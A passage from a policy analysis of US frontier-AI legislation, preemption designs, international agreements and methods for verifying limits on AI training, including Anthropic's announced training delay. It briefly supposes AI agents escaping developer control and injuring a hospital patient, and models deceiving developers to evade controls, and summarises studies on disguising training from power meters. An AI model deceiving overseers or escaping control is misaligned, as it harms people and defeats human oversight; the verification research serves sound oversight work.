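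This power is narrower than the one in the Senate draft, which would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The narrower power would be easier to defend in court and less likely to delay harmless products. However, an emergency order may come too late. The government can tell a company to switch off a model on the company's servers, but it cannot recall published or stolen weights. The power would therefore work best together with tests before release.

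Maloy's support is significant because Maloy represents Utah, where the White House helped defeat a Republican's frontier-model bill in February. Maloy praised the act for letting Utah and other states set their own safeguards. The support of one Republican does not amount to a coalition, but it shows that a floor can appeal to conservatives who care about states' rights.

Safety groups had asked for much of this in September. In a letter published by ARI (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and organisations including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that preserved state laws. Trahan probably changed her position on preemption partly because of this pressure and partly because, after the election, Democrats no longer need to offer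 a Republican majority preemption to get a vote on a bill. But companies wanted preemption more than anything else in the earlier drafts, so a federal floor gives them much less reason to support a bill.

### Who should write the law?

Senate Democrats also disagree about which committee should lead. On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to propose a select committee on AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had made a similar proposal in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In his letter, Hickenlooper asked for a "day-one plan" that would support outside evaluation, reduce cyber and biological risks, and hold companies accountable (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also asked the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems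 develop better AI systems without human control.

Van Hollen replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee, mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies, and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Democrats chose Schumer over Van Hollen on December 1 but did not settle the committee question. Twelve of them voted for Van Hollen (Lee, 2026, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*).

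A new committee could help because AI falls under at least half a dozen existing committees, and few of them have staff who can judge a company's technical claims. Its usefulness would depend on its powers. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence can send bills to the floor, but the Special Committee on Aging can only study problems and hold hearings. Joint committees usually cannot send bills to the floor, though the main exception, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, dominated American nuclear policy from 1946 until the 1970s. Hickenlooper wants the new body to "complement" the others, which suggests it would mostly investigate.

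The Commerce Committee would then still write the main bill. Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is in line to replace Ted Cruz as chair. In October she released a framework that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Amy Klobuchar had insisted on a federal role in testing during the autumn talks. Cruz blocked a bill for mandatory pre-release testing but supports a national standard that overrides state laws. Without the chair, he could no longer keep a testing bill off the agenda, but he could still help sustain or defeat a filibuster.

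The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Democrats hoped to establish guardrails quickly. A select committee could slow them down, because the Senate would first have to agree on its powers, appoint members and hire staff. Hickok and Rotenberg are more worried about secrecy. They consider Schumer's closed 2023 forums a serious mistake and want the work done in public. Public hearings would make it harder for companies to tell senators one thing and voters another, though some evidence about weapons and unreleased models would have to stay confidential.

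The White House's position affects whatever Senate committees write. It has asked for broad preemption without a new AI regulator, and Trump opposes strong regulation. But Democrats could cite his November remark about "minimum guardrails" to present a modest law to him as something he had already endorsed.

### How preemption would affect one developer

Suppose a San Francisco company has $2 billion in annual revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to it in full. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its staff discover that they lost control of an AI agent, that the agent disrupted a hospital's computers, and that a patient was injured. They have already shut down the agent, so nobody is in imminent danger.

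The table shows what the company would have to do under each design. The moratorium, like those of 2025, comes without federal rules. The ceiling and the floor both use the federal duties in the June House draft, so they differ only in their effect on state law.

| | State laws alone | Moratorium | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
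| Report the incident | New York by 9 a.m. on March 4, California by March 16 | No duty | CAISI by March 16 | New York by 9 a.m. on March 4, California and CAISI by March 16 |
| Undergo outside audits | No | No | Every six months | Every six months |
| File risk summaries in California and a disclosure statement in New York | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million | None under these laws | $1 million per violation per day | All of the state and federal penalties |

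A moratorium would suspend every duty in the table, and the state laws would apply again once it expired. The company might still have to report to the European Commission if it offered the model in Europe.

The ceiling is stricter than state law in some ways. The company would have to hire an auditor, which neither state requires. If it reported ten days late, it could owe the federal government up to $10 million, compared with $1 million to each state for a first violation. But it would not have to report the incident to any government until March 16, 12 days after New York's deadline.

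The gap in the House draft's definition of an incident would also matter more under a ceiling. If a model deceived its developers to get around their controls but nobody was hurt, the company might not have to tell anyone, whereas under a floor the state laws could still require a report.

The floor's main drawback is that the company would have to send three reports about the same accident. A federal deadline of 72 hours would mostly solve this, because both states could then accept the federal rule in place of their own. The company would then send one report to CAISI and a copy to New York.

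Congress could also pass something between a pure ceiling and a pure floor. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, offers the Clean Air Act as a model for federal standards that leave states some authority. For new cars, California can set stricter standards if it gets a federal waiver, and other states can copy them but cannot write a third set. An AI law built this way would leave companies with at most two sets of rules. But Congress and Trump revoked several of California's waivers in 2025, so Democrats would want better protection against revocation than the car rules provided.

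### What could pass

There are few forecasts, and some predate the election. Before the midterms, LawAI thought the push for a preemption deal would most likely produce nothing, because the parties were too polarised and too many interest groups had to be satisfied. Smith is more hopeful in an article published after the vote, suggesting that the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. The routes below are listed from most to least likely.

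#### Narrow bills

A law that gives CAISI a permanent legal basis probably has the best chance of passing. In June, the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would have to start again in the new Congress, but it already has a Republican sponsor, and the administration uses CAISI and wants it to promote American interests abroad. Republicans would have to accept a permanent testing body that a future Democratic president could make more demanding, and Democrats would have to accept, at least for now, that companies can refuse its tests.

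Child safety also has support in both parties. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in October 2025 to keep AI companions away from minors, and Cruz said he wanted to concentrate on the subject. But to agree on a text, Republicans would have to give up using a child-safety law to override stricter state laws, and some Democrats would have to accept less liability for companies than they want. Some members of both parties also object to age checks on privacy and free-speech grounds.

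A bill on incident reporting would do more about frontier models. It would give the government information to send through the planned US-China channel. Developers have already promised the White House to monitor their models, but they would have to accept a legal deadline for reporting incidents. Safety groups would have to accept a narrow law that doesn't require tests or let the government stop a model, and they might fear that Congress would then consider the problem solved. That fear is reasonable, but several years of reports would make a stronger law easier to write and defend.

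Congress could also pass an emergency power as a standalone bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bipartisan bill in July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill covers few subjects but grants the government a lot of power, so it will probably be harder to pass than the others. Democrats would have to trust the Trump administration not to use it against a company it disliked, and Republicans would have to trust the next Democratic administration. Quick court review would help with both concerns.

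Congress seems more likely than not to enact a law on at least one of these subjects by the end of 2028, most likely CAISI or child safety.

#### The defense bill

Congress usually finishes the NDAA in December, and some members want to amend this year's bill to tighten export controls on AI chips. The amendment suits a defense bill better than preemption does, because export controls are already part of national-security policy. It also has support from Democrats and from Republicans who are suspicious of China.

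The obstacle to a chip export amendment is the president's trade policy. The Commerce Department tightened its export rules in November, so the administration can argue that a law is unnecessary. Trump also plans to meet Xi again in mid-December and may want to keep the freedom to loosen the rules in a deal. A year earlier, the Senate's version of the NDAA would have required chipmakers to offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China, but negotiators removed the provision. An amendment now would reduce the White House's bargaining power with China and could reduce Nvidia's sales. Supporters might have to let the president waive its requirements, which would weaken the amendment considerably.

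The defense authorization bill (NDAA) of late 2027 may be a better opportunity for AI safety. Democrats will control both armed services committees, and they could add incident reporting or a statute for CAISI if Republicans would accept them. A veto would be risky for Trump. Congress overrode his December 2020 veto of the NDAA, the only override of his first term.

#### Turning the Accord into law

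Six companies have agreed to the White House Accord and said that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. A bill could require every large frontier developer to have the same four layers of control. This would protect the signatories from competitors that save money by skipping these controls. Trump could also present the law as his own achievement, which would give him a significant reason to sign it.

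Republicans would have to give somebody the power to enforce the rules. Democrats and safety groups would have to accept a framework in which companies still choose many of their own standards, an arrangement the safety groups rejected in their September letter. A possible compromise would let companies write the standards first and let CAISI reject weak ones. Congress should also require auditors to publish a summary of their findings.

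This route is plausible in late 2027, but probably not earlier. The companies have until the end of January to set minimum internal standards, and Congress will learn more from the first completed audits than from more promises. If the audits go badly, the case for a law will be stronger, but the companies may be less keen on one.

#### A comprehensive law

A comprehensive law would set safety duties, require audits and government testing, give the government some power over dangerous models, and decide what happens to state laws. House Democrats could pass one without Republican votes. Winning over four Republican senators and getting Trump's signature would be harder, and the changes needed to do so might lose Democratic votes that the bill also needs.

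The history of federal preemption suggests a limited bargain. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that major preemption laws have typically been bipartisan and that Congress has rarely preempted an entire policy area. The best time for preemption seems to be after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are entrenched. Frontier-model laws may be near that point, since three large states have them and the texts are still similar. WLF concluded in June that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise, and the election has made compromise more necessary.

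In the most plausible deal, Republicans would accept mandatory government testing and a power to issue corrective orders. Democrats would accept a ceiling on state frontier-model laws for a few years, while states would keep their rules on the use of AI. Companies would get one set of rules but would have to let officials examine their models before release. Safety groups would lose a permanent floor. They might reasonably refuse if the federal duties were no stronger than California's, but a law with real testing could protect people better than three state laws that mostly require disclosure.

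Trump could still veto it, and Democrats may prefer to wait for a new president in 2029. As a rough guess, such a law has a one in four chance of passing before then. A serious accident could quickly raise those odds. In 2002, an accounting reform bill moved slowly after the collapse of Enron, but after WorldCom admitted fraud that June, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks, by 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. Congress already had a draft ready, which is a good reason to keep working on AI bills that look hopeless.

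#### A deal in the lame duck

Cruz said in September that any markup would have to take place after the election. Republicans have a reason to want one, because they control both chambers only until January 3. But they still need seven Democratic senators to end debate, and Democrats can expect better terms a few weeks later. A deal would require Republicans to offer something close to the Democrats' preferred bill, and Democrats to believe that Trump would sign it now but not in 2027. With no published Senate text and about four weeks left, a comprehensive law in this session is very unlikely. The outgoing Congress could still pass a small bill by unanimous consent.

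### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

Some opponents of frontier AI have turned to the courts instead of waiting for Congress. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

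The plaintiffs have a difficult case. California generally lets private plaintiffs sue under its unfair-competition law only if they have lost money or property, and the most serious danger they describe has not happened. A judge may also hesitate to decide a question of national policy that Congress has debated for years. But the suit could matter even without succeeding completely. If it gets past the early motions, the companies may have to hand over internal documents about risks, which could influence public opinion and the next bill. The suit also gives companies another reason to care how Congress words preemption. The June House draft would not preempt lawsuits under general state laws, so companies that want protection from cases like this one would have to ask for a much broader law.

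## What international agreement is still feasible

American export controls can slow Chinese developers, but the United States has no legal power to supervise how they train and test models in China. Governments that worry about frontier models everywhere therefore still need an international agreement. The most likely agreements are those that countries would gain little by breaking, such as shared tests and warnings about incidents. Mutual acceptance of audits and a common standard among allies could follow within a few years, but they depend heavily on what the US government requires domestically. The United States and China could not reliably verify compliance with a limit on training today, even if they wanted one, and would probably need until the early 2030s to develop the means.

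### Shared testing methods

Any country with a competent testing institute can join an agreement on how to test models. The existing network of institutes has run joint exercises and published guidance, though without China. Members can check each other's results by repeating the tests, and a government that ignored the shared methods would gain almost nothing.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) found that governments can already make verifiable agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, as long as the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. That risk is the main limit on what they can share. The United States and China probably could not accept it for detailed test questions about making pathogens. But both countries could test the same open Chinese model for, say, how readily it helps with cyberattacks, and compare their results without revealing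 a secret model.

### Incident notification

The planned channel between the United States and China is the most important attempt so far. Other countries need warnings too, because an agent that escapes from a company in California could do damage in Brazil. Nuclear safety offers a good precedent. In 1986 the Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl accident until Swedish monitors detected the radiation, and within five months governments had agreed on a convention that requires early warning of such accidents.

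Nobody can verify that a government has no incidents to report. Victims of a runaway AI agent may find traces of it, but they would struggle to prove whose model it was and when the developer knew about the problem. A government that hid an incident might avoid embarrassment, but it would not gain a lasting advantage. Governments could start by sharing the reports that companies are already required to make. The European Union and California require some reports, while the US federal government depends on voluntary ones until Congress acts.

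### Mutual recognition of audits

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts another country's audit instead of repeating it. Companies would save money, and small countries would benefit from audits they could not carry out themselves. Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* argues for extending independent evaluation beyond the United States, where Fathom has long campaigned for it.

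Before countries could accept each other's AI audits, at least two governments would need compulsory audits of similar quality, and few have any. Illinois's audits start in 2028, and the White House Accord has no common standard for its auditors. Regulators could observe some of each other's audits and repeat a sample. One country could still license lenient auditors to attract companies, whose models would then enter every other member's market.

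Other industries suggest that regulators take time to trust each other's work. The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but the American regulator did not recognise the inspectors of every member state until 2019. Regulators can also lose that trust quickly. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China and Europe grounded the aircraft before the United States, whose regulator had certified it.

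Governments might find it easier to trust a shared evaluator than each other's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with that access could report to several governments if Anthropic and the US government allowed it.

### A minimum standard among a few states

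A small group of countries could agree on minimum duties for frontier developers, such as testing for biological and cyber risks, securing model weights and reporting incidents. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada would be natural founders. Members would mainly check whether the others had passed adequate laws and enforced them. A government that enforced its law weakly would save its companies some money and perhaps let them release models a few months earlier. The other members could respond by restricting those companies' access to their markets, as some researchers proposed in 2023.

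*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a stronger agreement. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This is far from current practice, since the American institute cannot require developers to give it access to a model.

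Bank regulation shows that a small group can set a standard without a treaty. Regulators from 12 countries agreed in Basel in 1988 on how much capital banks should hold, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted the rule. In AI, however, the governments that promised at Seoul to set shared risk thresholds missed their deadline. A group without the United States could still set conditions for selling AI in its members' markets, but it would have little control over how models are trained in California.

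### Binding limits on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers AI far smarter than humans a threat to human survival, has drafted a complete treaty. Under the terms in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition that:

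- bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold
- approves and monitors runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations
- allows no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites
- restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty impossible to verify
- uses sanctions against violators and, if necessary, disrupts their projects

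At $2 per chip-hour, a training run at the upper limit would cost about $1.4 million, so the ban would affect many companies besides the leading ones. Nearly every country would eventually have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

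A government could gain far more by cheating on a treaty to halt AI training than by cheating under any other option. If it trained in secret while everyone else stopped, it could get a long lead in a technology with enormous military value. Nobody has tried such a treaty for AI. The closest precedents are nuclear arms control and the American restrictions on chip exports, which China never agreed to.

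### How inspectors would check a limit

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no data centres are hidden.

#### Finding the chips

Inspectors would start with the chip factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that fewer than two dozen could make reasonably advanced chips as of 2023, so a register could follow each new AI chip from production to destruction. One method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) is for inspectors to count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure nobody moves them.

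A trusted server can also help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a response within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Chips that companies have already bought are a harder problem. About 8,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a year while using roughly 11 megawatts, about as much power as 9,000 American homes. A government could probably disguise a site of that size as an ordinary factory, so the other side would also need sales records, intelligence and the right to inspect suspicious buildings at short notice.

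#### Seeing what the chips do

Under a limit on training, companies could still run finished models, so inspectors would have to tell the two activities apart. In large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Power use doesn't follow this regular pattern when models are answering users' questions.

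Three studies from 2026 tested ways to detect AI training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari) used the sensors already built into chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp) used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham) simulated a meter for an entire data centre.

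| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in sensors | 98% accuracy, but only 43% against the best disguise | The operator controls the software and could fake the readings |
| Probe on the power cables | 97% accuracy | Tested on one chip; inspectors need physical access |
| Meter for the whole site | Caught at least 96% of undisguised training | Simulated data; other work with a regular cycle also sets it off |

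The third approach is the most practical, because inspectors could install and protect a meter without touching the chips. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of hiding training from the meter. The most effective one concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with the disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing. The false-alarm rate was 0.1%, so inspectors watching 1,000 sites might get about one false alarm a day. They should therefore inspect a site after an alarm before accusing anyone.

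A power meter cannot show what a model is learning. To let inspectors check that, the operator could record its code, data and saved copies of the model, and the inspectors could repeat randomly chosen training steps on computers both sides trust. The inspectors would also need to know that the records were complete, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring everything that passes through a data centre's connection to the outside world.

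Engineers have begun to build such systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network monitoring with repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes another company's test site, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. Amodo has a commercial reason to be optimistic, but the field needs test sites that publish their failures.

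#### What is ready, and what is not

Inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. A large secret project needs many skilled people, any of whom might talk. But Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. A government can also threaten their families to keep them quiet.

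Chips that reliably count their own operations are much further away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become common. A programme starting in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. It may be enough for the chips to show evidence of tampering, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use, even if they cannot prevent it.

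Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. The current pilots hardly count as serious effort. A cruder system, with foreign inspectors permanently inside data centres, could start sooner if governments accepted a higher risk of espionage.

### How falling training costs weaken a limit

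Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, so a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would then take about 1.2 × 10^22. The 16 chips that anyone could keep under the MIRI treaty would need five years to train that model today, but only about three weeks then.

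Lowering the threshold to keep pace would eventually mean monitoring ordinary computers, so MIRI wants to restrict research as well. It argues that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could keep track of them. This argument was reasonable in 2025, but it weakens as AI does more of the research.

Developers may also need fewer large data centres. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up. If it can, inspectors will have to watch many small sites. A limit on computing power alone could therefore work for some years, but probably not for the decades that MIRI thinks may be necessary.

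### Can companies slow down by themselves?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining, the first and largest stage, would start in January instead of November so that Anthropic could improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how closely the model behaves as its developers intend. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop better ones.

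*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates how much time such measures gain. Its median estimate is that the delay of at least six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic can continue its other research in the meantime and start the postponed run with better methods. Keeping up the 14-day wait would do more, delaying AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about two months.

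In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters can both be right, because six weeks could erase much of Anthropic's lead but gives the public little time while competitors keep working. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), all the companies might be better off if everyone slowed down, but one that slowed down alone would risk falling behind.

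In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a joint slowdown, in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Companies cannot safely arrange one in private, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would need government support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed a law with five elements:

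- risk assessments
- mandatory tests and audits
- embedded outside evaluators
- a speed limit on using AI to build better AI
- measures to pace frontier development as a whole

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason not to rely on Amodei's promises, but also an argument for the kind of law he proposes. Lifland's objection is more fundamental. The forecasters think that making the risks very small would take many years, whereas Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. An American slowdown could therefore erase the lead long before the risks were that small, unless China slowed down too.

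### Convergence without a treaty

Companies that sell worldwide already face similar rules on severe risks and incidents in Europe and California. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a safeguard built in to satisfy the European Commission may also protect people in Japan or Brazil. Better protection of the model's weights helps people in every country too.

Other effects stop at the border. Companies send incident reports only to the authorities that require them, and they can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with Llama models that could interpret images. As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models could fall below California's compute threshold. European and Californian rules have therefore come close to setting a common standard for how Western companies document and manage risk, but not for how powerful a model may be. A Chinese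 company that sells mostly at home can ignore both sets of rules.

Congress cannot preempt European law. If it blocked state AI laws without replacing them, the EU would be the main source of binding rules for American frontier developers, and the companies would have more reason to ask the US government to oppose those rules. A federal law that overrode state laws but imposed serious duties of its own might help national rules converge, because foreign regulators could recognise one American standard more easily than several state laws.

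A federal floor would let states continue to experiment. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot", so they may well want to go further. Amodei also prefers a floor, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

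### Would an agreement bind only the honest?

Supporters of a halt argue that nobody can predict which training run will produce a model that people cannot control, and that a limit on training comes too late once such a model exists. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, and would create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these drawbacks. The AI Futures Project also wants a delay, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If the danger is as great as these groups believe, smaller agreements are inadequate. But Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they suggest building up to it in stages.

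People can favour modest cooperation without agreeing on how likely AI is to cause extinction. The United States and China would both suffer from an AI agent that neither controls, just as both would suffer from an accidental war. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He wants Washington to work with China on safety while keeping US export controls. Because China objects to those controls, there is reason to begin with measures that do not affect the race to build powerful AI.

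Sceptics reply that democracies would keep an agreement and dictatorships would cheat, much as the Trump administration has argued. Ansari considers Milton Mueller's version the strongest. Mueller argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governments could restrict it only by controlling computers everywhere, which is unrealistic. There is some historical support for the sceptics. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Inspections helped the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeed for years, but the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew in 2019.

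Sceptics are right that a limit on AI training would put honest countries at a disadvantage if nobody could check compliance. Their argument is much weaker against shared tests and incident warnings, because honest countries could take part and keep developing AI.

The United States and China could start working on ways to verify limits on AI training before either government limits its own models. There is a Cold War precedent in nuclear testing. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a limit on the size of nuclear tests in 1974 but did not bring it into force until 1990, after they had agreed on better verification. In 1988, their scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of checking the limit. American and Chinese engineers could do something similar with AI by trying to hide small training runs from each other's power meters.
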